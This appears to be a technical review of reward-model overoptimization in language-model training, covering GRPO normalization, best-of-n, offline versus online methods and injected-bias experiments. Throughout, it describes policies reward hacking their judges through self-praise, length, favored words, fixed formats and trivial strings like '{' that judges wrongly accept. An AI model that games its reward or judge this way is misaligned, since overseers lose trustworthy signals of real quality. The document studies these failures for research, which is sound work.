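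Ties are common with right-or-wrong rewards. *PAPO* (2026) reports a run in which the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 percent as more groups became uniformly right or uniformly wrong. If a developer added a small judge score to break the ties, that score alone would determine the advantages in those groups, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would scale its small differences up to full weight.

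Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this gives little protection. With the 0.0001 used by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a bonus of 0.01 still earns +1.69. They trained a recommender whose reward was the share of people who had suggested each title. Dividing by the standard deviation meant that a title one person in 40 had named could earn the same advantage as a title all 40 had named. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but another, with controls on list length, trained normally, so Li and colleagues treat the amplification as a worst case. They also tried dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps a group with tiny differences from counting as much as one with large differences.

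*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division. The two responses with the feature then get +0.375 for a bonus of 0.5 and +0.0075 for a bonus of 0.01. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that RLOO, which compares each response with the mean of the others, gives the same advantages up to a constant factor. Without the division, the size of the bonus matters as it does in the odds formula, where at β = 10 a bonus of 0.01 raises the share of responses with a feature from 5 percent to only 5.5 percent, while a bonus of 0.5 raises it to 89 percent.

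### How well judges rank models and single responses

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of judges as rankers of models. It ran 48 judges on the responses of 63 models to 500 prompts and compared the judges' rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Its measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best judge reached 0.83, so it reversed about one pair in twelve. An 8-billion-parameter reward model came next at 0.82. Judges that scored higher on RewardBench, which tests choices between single responses, did not always rank models better. Differences in prompts, and reward models tuned to RewardBench, may explain part of the mismatch.

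Biases in this study did not always cancel out. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first, and they gave GPT-4-0613 a median rank of 38, while human votes ranked it 27th. Judges whose bias varied more from model to model also ranked less accurately (correlation −0.56), as one would expect if a bias distorts a ranking only when it affects some models more than others.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both model rankings and single verdicts on the same 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models. For single verdicts they used Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

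| Judge | κ with human votes | τ with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The top two judges reversed only 2 of the 36 model pairs, although they agreed with individual votes only modestly better than chance would. Part of that disagreement comes from the voters, since each comparison has a single vote from a single user and κ would be low even for an excellent judge. The other three judges show that a good ranking is not guaranteed. On many pairs of models, even the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts, did not bring them to the human conclusion. Averaging removes random error, but it leaves an uneven bias in place. (Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may account for its result.)

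Close comparisons are the hardest. Gao and colleagues found strong judges whose rankings of 18 models correlated above 0.9 with Chatbot Arena's, but agreement fell sharply among pairs of models with similar ratings. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) explains why errors on close pairs affect a ranking so little. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two possible outcomes of a close comparison are almost equally likely, so a wrong verdict is weak evidence about either item's strength. On a set of school texts, the small model Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict on only 22 percent of pairs when their order was swapped, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their final rankings were about equally accurate, correlating at 0.68 and 0.69 with teachers' rankings.

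Brocai and Becker conclude that a judge that handles distant pairs well but decides close ones by a bad rule, such as length, is much better than one with the opposite pattern. That conclusion is sound for ranking. In training, however, most pairs the judge compares are close, and a policy can learn to satisfy the bad rule.

### The right order with the wrong distances

Suppose a judge ranks all responses to a prompt correctly but gets the differences between their scores wrong. These errors do not affect best-of-n, which depends only on the ranking, but they do affect KL-regularized training, which also depends on the size of the differences.

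For example, suppose a policy gives three responses of true quality 0, 2 and 3 with equal probability. An accurate judge scores them 0, 2 and 3, and a distorted one scores them 0, 2.9 and 3. Best-of-4 raises average quality from 1.67 to 2.78 with either judge. Under a KL penalty at β = 2, training on the accurate judge's scores raises the probability of the best response to 88 percent and average quality to 2.87. With the distorted judge, these figures are only 55 percent and 2.55, because the second-best response scores almost as high as the best. Part of the gap in quality arises because the distorted judge moves the policy less, but an accurate judge would still reach 2.65 at the same divergence.

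GRPO's division removes the overall scale of a group's scores but keeps their relative distances. In a group of these three responses, the advantages are −1.34, +0.27 and +1.07 with the accurate scores and −1.41, +0.67 and +0.74 with the distorted ones. If the judge had scored the middle response 0.5 instead, that response would have had a negative advantage even though the order was still correct.

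Errors that preserve the order of responses waste optimization pressure, but in the ideal case they can't reduce true quality. The covariance of quality and score determines how fast average quality changes with β, and it can't be negative when both put all responses in the same order. This fits an experiment with seven flawed verifiers, in which such errors did little harm.

The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, but a real policy shares its weights across prompts. Suppose answering briefly improves quality by 1 point on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, while the judge scores the changes as +3 and −1. The judge still ranks the brief and long answers correctly on every prompt. But if the policy can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, being brief everywhere raises its average score by 1 point and lowers its average true quality by half a point.

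## Best-of-n, offline and online training against the same imperfect judge

Any method that reached the optimal policy for a given KL penalty would exploit the judge's errors to the same degree, but real methods fall short of it in different ways. Best-of-n picks among responses the starting model already writes, online training keeps generating new ones, and offline training learns from a stored set. So how far a bias spreads and how soon true quality starts to fall depend on both the method and the judge.

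### A large judge in the role of the truth

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first extensive measurements of overoptimization in language models. Because human labels were too expensive, the researchers replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold judge. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each smaller judge, using best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO), at the time the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, and scored the results with the gold judge.

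As optimization continued, the training judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two simple curves fit the gold score. The table gives these curves and the results derived from them by calculus. In the table, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and c (α and β in the paper) are constants fitted separately for each method.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
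|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(a − c·d) | d(a − c·ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | a/(2c) | e^(a/c − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4c) | c·e^(a/c − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

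Larger training judges had a smaller c. In reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted judges of every size, so the whole benefit of a larger judge came from its smaller c. Because c is in the exponent, even a modest reduction moves the peak much further out. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the judges did hardly better than chance. Making four passes over the same labels was no better than making one, while using four times as many labels gave a substantial improvement.

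A larger policy did not exploit the judge faster. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and with almost the same gap between the two judges' scores. The comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a judge.

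The experiment also measures only the errors that a small judge makes in imitating the large gold judge, and misses the errors that both share. It treats the gold judge's verdicts as true quality, so if that judge overrates long answers, a policy that learns to write them appears to improve.

### What best-of-n costs

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a formula. Let u again be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given one. If there are no ties, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for an ordinary response, while for the best of n it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. Since ln u averages −1/n among winners, this comes to

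KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-4 sampling has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the base policy. The divergence rises to 1.84 nats for best-of-16, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10 for best-of-60,000. Once n is large, each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

The number of samples required limits how far best-of-n can optimize against a judge. In the earlier example with a ceiling on quality, true quality peaked at about 5 nats, which corresponds to best-of-400. By 54 nats, the policy had lost a fifth of its peak quality, and best-of-n would need about 8 × 10²³ samples per prompt to get that far. A reinforcement learning run doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from where the last one ended.

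Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound when responses can repeat. Their simplest counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. However large n is, the distribution of selected answers can't diverge from the model's by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. Paragraph-length answers usually meet this condition at moderate n, but one-word answers don't, and plotting their quality against the formula would overstate how far best-of-n had moved from the model.

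In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for the same rise or fall in gold score. Theory doesn't predict a large difference. In the earlier example, where a feature found in 5 percent of responses gets a half-point bonus and quality has a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 raises the feature's frequency to about 10 percent, and the ideal policy at the same divergence raises it to 12. But a real training run also changes the policy in ways unrelated to the score, and those changes add to the divergence. A KL of 10 nats therefore reflects different amounts of optimization in the two methods, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare them. When they plotted the gold score against the training judge's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat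 higher peak.

Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty is less encouraging for anyone who relies on it as a defense. At a given divergence, a policy trained with the penalty scored higher with the training judge than one trained without it, but its gold score was not measurably higher. The penalty worked like stopping early. This agrees with the theory, in which the ideal policy has the highest possible training-judge score for its divergence, but not necessarily the highest quality. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

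Stopping early is still useful. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that as the penalty shrank, models trained with GRPO produced shorter answers, some with no reasoning, that still earned the reward. The paper attributes this to the way GRPO averages its loss over each response, which favors shorter answers. Giving more weight to format in the reward countered this.

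### How much optimization a set of labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the results depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of labeled comparisons and K is the KL budget, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

Suppose the gold scores of responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Exponential reweighting at strength β then raises the average score by β and produces a KL divergence of β²/2 nats from the original policy. At a divergence of K nats, the gain is therefore √(2K), which is the most any policy can achieve. That explains why the early gains in the 2022 experiments were close to proportional to d.

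The number of labels sets the other limit on the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and, in this model, give no information about any others. The best of m independent normal draws is on average at most √(2 ln m) above the mean, so even perfect use of the labels can't gain more than roughly √(2 ln 2M), or somewhat less if only some of the labeled responses are relevant to a given prompt.

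The law implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. A developer who collects 500 times as many labels can raise the budget by about 6.2 nats. The extra labels bring only a modest benefit, because √(ln M) rises by just 40 percent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

To test the law, the team trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from a gold judge with 70 billion. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from one fixed model, then applied best-of-n and exponential reweighting to them. For each trained judge, they recorded the highest gold score that any n achieved. With the smallest judge and best-of-n, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. The fit for ln M, at 99.0 percent, was not significantly different, but √(ln M) fit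 significantly better for the two larger judges. The trend also held when the team randomly flipped a third of the labels.

This lets developers set a budget before training, which the 2022 curves allowed only after they had been fitted. But the theory assumes that the judge makes the best possible estimate from its labels. Optimizing too hard against such a judge wastes effort without lowering the expected gold score. The theory therefore predicts a plateau, and any decline in the expected score must come from a judge whose estimates are not the best possible.

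The labels in these experiments were also unbiased by construction, since they came from the gold judge. If the labeler overrates a feature, the training judge learns that bias more precisely from more labels, and a larger KL budget then gives the policy more room to exploit it. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policy either. All the responses came from the starting model, so the experiments can't reveal errors that appear only on text that model would almost never write.

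### Two routes by which a bias grows

During online training, a response that was too rare to appear in the first thousand batches can become common by the second thousand. If the judge overrates that response, training has exposed an error in the judge that no dataset contained.

Offline training can't discover errors this way, but it can exaggerate a bias that is already in the labels. If the longer response usually wins, a policy can fit the labels partly by making long responses more likely in general, and its new responses aren't scored to show when they have become too long. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports a related effect in Gemma2 after DPO training on labels from two reward models. Its answers on MT-Bench became 16 percent longer with one reward model and 26 percent longer with the other, and bold text increased by 43 and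 33 percent, respectively.

Offline training also has a weakness that doesn't depend on judge bias. The DPO loss compares the winner's probability only with the loser's, so it can reach the same value whether both are high or both are low. If both fall, the lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with three possible responses. The dataset contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. A policy that splits its probability equally between these two minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third response, which nobody has judged.

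Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that offline and online training would arrive at the same policy given unlimited computation and data that cover every possible response. They also observe that online training usually adds no new information about quality, because the judge that scores its new responses learned from the same stored comparisons that an offline method would use.

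Direct comparisons do not support a general rule that online training is more exploitable than offline training, even though only online training tests new outputs on the judge as the policy learns.

### Online training did better with the same labels

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared offline and online training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used a gold judge with 11 billion parameters to relabel four public preference datasets, then trained offline policies directly on the relabeled pairs. They also trained a smaller judge on those pairs, with 770 million parameters, the same size as the policies. This judge compared fresh pairs of the online policies' own responses, and the online policies trained on the results. Both kinds of policy used IPO, a close relative of DPO with a squared loss, so the only difference in the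 training itself was where the responses came from. The gold judge then measured each policy's win rate against a fixed opponent.

Online and offline training both overoptimized, as their win rates rose and then fell with increasing KL divergence. But online policies generally won more often at the same divergence, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. Online training did better even though offline training had a tuning advantage, since the team pooled offline results over many settings and ran online training with just one.

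In these runs, the online judge agreed less with the gold judge as the policy moved away from the pairs the online judge was trained on, which is what the first route would suggest. Online training still performed better.

The team then tested possible explanations, including that online training simply sees a wider range of responses. They saved every labeled pair from an online run and gave the whole collection to an offline learner. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm. So on most of these tasks, a label helps most if the learner trains on it while the policy is still likely to write the labeled response.

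Better responses didn't close the gap either. When both responses in every pair came from a very good policy already trained online, the offline learner improved only slightly on its starting model. It did better when at least one response in each pair came from that starting model.

One can also use a policy as a judge by checking which of two responses has gained more probability, or lost less, relative to the starting model. Offline policies picked the labeled winner in 60 to 70 percent of stored pairs and online policies in slightly under half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. The offline policies often got this accuracy by lowering the probability of both responses, but the loser's more. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found little or no relation between this kind of accuracy and response quality among models of the same size.

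A plausible reason for the online advantage is that fresh scores correct some mistakes even when they introduce others. If an online policy drifts toward rambling or broken text, most judges will give that text lower scores. An offline policy that drifts the same way gets no such signal, so its own extrapolation errors add to the errors in the labels. Fresh scores correct only faults the judge can recognize, and they make a fault worse if the judge rewards it.

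The result has exceptions. With a simpler loss that only imitates the winning responses, offline training on the Chatbot Arena data matched online training and slightly beat it at high divergence. Larger policies also narrowed the gap, though slowly. In the analysis by Tajwar and colleagues, online sampling helps most when the highest-scoring responses are rare under the starting model, and offline training can be enough when they are already common. By the same reasoning, if a judge gives its highest scores to a rare kind of bad response, online training is better at finding it. The judges in the experiments of Tang and colleagues had ordinary learning errors, which may not have included any that rewarded rare bad responses so highly.

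### Offline training can decline before it has seen all the data

Rafailov and colleagues used stored preferences to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a third offline loss, SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. Quality again rose and then fell as divergence increased, although no separate judge took part in training. Under a loose constraint, most runs of the largest model peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Because this decline began during the first pass, repeating the data too often can't explain it.

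The 2022 reinforcement learning curve fit these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fit about equally well. The data therefore don't show which of these two curves is right, and the reinforcement learning curve's good fit is weak evidence that offline and online training fail for the same reason.

Small models were worse affected. The model with 1 billion parameters began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. To see what the policies had learned, the team measured how much of the change in a response's probability could be explained by its length alone. Length explained more in the smallest model than in the two larger ones, and more under a tight KL constraint than under a loose one. The paper's hypothesis is that a policy with little capacity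 or a tight constraint relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred responses from rejected ones. If so, a tight constraint keeps the policy close to its starting point, but a larger share of the change it allows goes toward length.

DPO with a length penalty also overoptimized, possibly more severely, which suggests that the policy could exploit simple features other than length.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) traces part of the problem to the KL constraint. DPO has no explicit KL penalty, but near the starting model its loss contains a squared term that acts like one if the responses come from the current policy. With stored responses, the term restrains the policy only on text the starting model tends to write. As the policy moves away from that model, the term becomes weaker where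 it is most needed and can even push probability toward responses outside the data.

Their remedy is to weight each stored pair by how likely the current policy is to write both responses, relative to the starting model, and to cap that weight. The weighted pairs then approximate fresh samples. When the policy has moved so far that it would hardly ever write the stored responses, the weights shrink and training slows to a halt.

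They tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using a gold judge for the summarization task. Under a weak constraint, most existing offline methods peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined. The weighted version held steady or kept improving, and stopped moving at a d of about 5.5, or 30 nats. In a separate test on dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.1 percent for ordinary DPO. These gains are moderate, and on AlpacaEval 2.0 another method did slightly better. Weighting also can't provide judgments of responses outside the stored data, so it keeps the policy from drifting but can't show whether any drift that does occur is an improvement.

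In the dialogue test, the ranking of methods also depended on the reference judge. With a reward model as judge, DPO with a length correction won 83.9 percent of comparisons, ahead of ordinary DPO at 81.8 percent. With GPT-4 as judge, it won 58.0 percent and came last of the five methods.

### Several methods with one flawed judge

The experiments so far used judges with whatever errors they happened to have. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee compared three methods on one preference set with a known bias in *Alignment Tampering* (2026). They built a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", so GPT-4.1 preferred those answers for their quality and the labels came to favor the word. PPO and best-of-n used scores from a reward model trained on these labels, while DPO used the labels directly. PPO and DPO both raised the share of responses containing the word from 19 to 100 percent,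 and best-of-16 raised it from 20 to 60 percent.

DPO, the offline method, spread the bias as completely as PPO, the online one, with the word appearing in 100 percent of outputs for both. The lower figure for best-of-n doesn't show that it resists bias better at equal optimization pressure, because best-of-16 moves at most 1.84 nats of KL divergence from the base model, while DPO and PPO trained until they reached that ceiling. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether PPO or DPO would have spread the word further at a given level of quality.

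Online algorithms also differ in how much reward hacking they produce. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately absurd reward to train models that read images and text. The reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. A much larger model judged which responses counted as reward hacking. With GRPO, between 48 and 53 percent of responses did at every model size tested, compared with 67 to 68 percent with RLOO. DAPO, a GRPO variant that changes how the algorithm clips its updates, did as badly as RLOO when the model had 2 billion parameters (67 percent) but had the lowest share of all when it had 8 billion (46 percent).

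Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable, arguing that its normalization dilutes extreme scores. The arithmetic supports this only for extreme scores. If one response in a group of eight uses the phrase, RLOO gives it an advantage of +6 and GRPO gives it +2.65. If the reward is instead a bonus of 0.01 for a favored word and the responses are otherwise equal, RLOO's advantage drops to +0.01 while GRPO's is still +2.65. GRPO best withstood a huge, crude error, but it may therefore be more vulnerable than RLOO when the judge's bias is small.

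## Injected biases and how a policy finds and spreads them

When a policy trains on a real judge, it is hard to tell how much of a rising score comes from any one bias, because the judge has many biases and there is no direct measure of true quality. Wang and colleagues, who listed self-praise among the habits seen in rubric-based training, avoided this problem by deliberately adding a bias to a judge. They call their test environment CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL).

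### A clean score and a known bonus

In CHERRL, one judge marks each response against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. This mark is the clean score. Another judge checks only whether the response has one chosen feature, and returns 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The policy's reward is

reward = clean score + α × detector result,

with α = 0.5 in the main runs. The average gap between the reward and the clean score is therefore half the share of responses in which the detector found the feature, and the researchers could follow it at every step.

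The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The prompts came from VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. Wang and colleagues ran four experiments on each dataset, one for each bias. The lexical bias rewarded specific wording, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a "feel free" closing on HealthBench. The tone bias rewarded blessings and warm closings, the format bias rewarded a fixed three-part structure, and the self-praise bias rewarded statements that the answer was good.

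This bonus is half the range of the clean score, so a response with the feature and a clean score of 0.5 ties with a perfect response that lacks it. CHERRL therefore shows how a policy exploits a strong, consistent bias. Its results apply to small biases only to the extent that GRPO's normalization makes the size of the bonus unimportant.

The clean score also comes from an ordinary judge with whatever biases Qwen3.5-27B already has. Two of the researchers marked outputs from 24 training steps by hand, and their marks differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. Because they used the same rubrics as the judge, this check could not reveal flaws in the rubrics.

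The team dated the start of exploitation by requiring two signals to reach their thresholds at the same step. The reward gap had to reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature had to reach 15, 20, 25 or 30 percent. Each of the 12 threshold combinations gives a step, and the most frequent step is taken as the onset. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.08 to 0.12 means that the detector found the feature in 16 to 24 percent of all responses. The onset therefore comes well after the policy first earns the bonus, and by then the feature has already begun to spread.

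### Six of the eight biases took hold

| Dataset | Bias | Onset step | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |

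(The odds ratio measures how often the feature accompanied good answers early in training.)

In these six runs, the reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. The other two runs, with the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench, showed no exploitation, and their reward stayed close to the clean score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy wrote these features too rarely to find the bonus in the time available.

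The team then tested the trained policies on benchmarks. The closest match for the VerInstruct runs is IFBench, which also tests instruction following, and the closest for the HealthBench runs is HealthBench itself.

| Reward in training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With lexical bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |
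| With format bias | 27.3 | – |
| With tone bias | – | 43.2 |

All three biases left the VerInstruct policies worse than the model they started from. On HealthBench, the lexical and tone biases erased most, but not all, of the gain from training. Self-praise did the most damage on both datasets, although the policy found it last. These are single runs, so differences of a point or two are not reliable.

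The result was different on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges pairs of responses. The VerInstruct policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5 there, while the one trained on the clean score alone scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge also favors some of the learned habits. But the self-praising HealthBench policy did badly on Arena-Hard, so the explanation can't simply be that the judge favors self-praise in general.

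### What determines how soon a policy finds a bias

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in onset to how closely each feature goes with good answers. They counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5, and computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any onset:

odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful answers / odds among unsuccessful ones.

Suppose 10 of 100 successful answers have the feature and 20 of 100 unsuccessful ones do. The odds are 10/90 and 20/80, for a ratio of 0.44. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful answers. Training on the clean score alone would then tend to spread the feature, and the bonus would add to that trend. If the ratio is below 1, as it is here, training on the clean score alone would tend to make the feature less common.

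Within each dataset, biases with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. If the two were unrelated, the three biases would fall into that order on both datasets one time in 36. But both low ratios and both very late onsets come from self-praise, so something else about self-praise could explain the largest differences equally well.

The paper's own check weakens the case further. The team repeated two of the runs, lexical on HealthBench and format on VerInstruct, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. They reported that the feature with the lower odds ratio still had the later onset, but in the published numbers it had the earlier onset at both bonuses. At 0.3, the lexical feature had a ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133, compared with 0.88 and step 316 for format. At 1.0, the lexical feature had a ratio of 0.87 and an onset at step 70, compared with 0.95 and step 262 for format. These comparisons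 are across datasets, so the pattern may still hold within each one, but they don't support a general rule.

The odds ratios also look too close to 1 to explain such long delays. If half of the answers without self-praise succeed, a ratio of 0.53 means about 35 percent of the answers with self-praise succeed. Even if every success scored 1 and every failure 0, self-praise would lower the average clean score by 0.15 points and bring a bonus of 0.5.

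An odds ratio doesn't show how common the feature was at the start. By the p(1 − p) rule for weak optimization pressure, a feature in 0.1 percent of responses gains percentage points almost 50 times more slowly at first than one in 5 percent with the same score advantage. Differences in starting prevalence could explain much of the variation in when exploitation began, and Wang and colleagues also suggest starting prevalence as the reason two runs showed no exploitation.

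### Changing how often the policy writes the feature

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested the role of starting prevalence by deliberately changing it. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a language-model judge that compared each answer with a reference. Such judges sometimes accept a response that consists only of "{" or "Thought process:". For 14 such patterns, the researchers measured how often each judge wrongly accepted the pattern and how often the policy wrote it before training. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 responses in each training step to get the expected number of undeserved rewards per step, which they call the pattern's exposure.

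If the policy writes a pattern in 4 percent of its responses and the judge accepts it a quarter of the time, the pattern earns about 2.6 rewards per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time, but that the policy writes in only 1 percent of responses, earns about 2.3. A static audit of the judge would rate the second pattern as more dangerous, but the policy should exploit the first one sooner.

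The original model almost never produced any of the patterns (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues added them through a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the fine-tuning examples, and they rotated these percentages across three starting policies. The same judge, with the same errors, therefore scored policies that started with different mixes of patterns.

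Of 33 runs with planted patterns, 12 led to exploitation, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern the judge accepted most readily came first in 6 of them, and the one the policy wrote most often came first in 2. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset. No pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step took hold within the 300 steps, and three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation.

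Accuracy was a poor guide to this risk for two of the judges. One was correct on 97.9 percent of the policy's ordinary answers, and policies from all three starting points exploited it. It had been fine-tuned from the other judge, which was correct on 93.3 percent and which only one policy in three exploited. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems, and the less accurate one on 13 percent.

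Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On a hard problem, most answers in a GRPO group get no reward, so an undeserved reward there produced about 2.6 times the advantage it did on an easy problem, where several honest answers were also correct.

Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in these runs, which is far from ordinary practice. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more with only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples, and exposure again predicted which pattern came first every time. The evidence comes from one small policy and crude exploits the researchers already knew about. Exposure also predicts only which pattern comes first, and in several runs another pattern that the judge accepted more often took over later.

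In CHERRL, the detector adds a bonus whenever it finds the feature, so exposure would depend almost entirely on how often the policy writes the feature. An odds ratio near 1 could still help, since a feature that doesn't lower the clean score keeps more of its bonus. I expect starting prevalence to matter more than the odds ratio, but nobody has varied them separately in the same experiment.

### How a bias spreads once the policy has found it

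Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a formula that separates the start of exploitation from its later growth. They consider a fixed verifier that passes or fails each response and never fails a correct one. Let p be the share of responses that pass, and q the share of passing responses that are actually wrong. For correct, wrongly passed and failed responses, let s_C, s_W and s_F be the directions in the policy's weights that raise each group's log-probability fastest. During training, the log-odds of a passing response being wrong then change at the rate

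p(1 − p) × [(s_W − s_C)·(s_C − s_F) + q × ‖s_W − s_C‖²].

The term without q is positive when the weight changes that favor correct responses over failed ones also favor wrongly passed responses over correct ones. While exploits are rare, q is close to zero and this term determines whether their share grows. The term with q is never negative, and it increases as exploits become more common. Suppose the term without q is −0.1 and the squared distance is 1. The share of exploits then shrinks if it is below 10 percent and grows if it is above. These directions change during training, so the formula describes the trend only at a given moment, but it shows how growth in exploits can cause further growth.

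In CHERRL, the lexical feature on HealthBench rose from 20 to 60 percent prevalence in 18 steps, while the format feature on VerInstruct took 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to how hard each feature is to produce. They explicitly asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature 300 times and used the biased judges to check the results. The model succeeded 100 percent of the time for the lexical feature, 98.7 percent for tone, 95 percent for self-praise and 66 percent for format.

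The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one slow run with one difficult feature. A fixed three-part structure may also have conflicted with the requirements in VerInstruct's own prompts. The test does show that a model can produce a feature easily and still be slow to discover the reward for it. The model praised itself 95 percent of the time when asked, but took more than 450 steps to exploit the bonus for self-praise.

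The size of the bonus had little effect on how fast the bias spread, which is expected because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Bonus | Lexical on HealthBench, 20% to 60% | Format on VerInstruct, 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | steps 139 to 168 | steps 171 to 311 |
| 0.5 | steps 93 to 111 | steps 171 to 311 |
| 1.0 | steps 80 to 100 | steps 169 to 312 |

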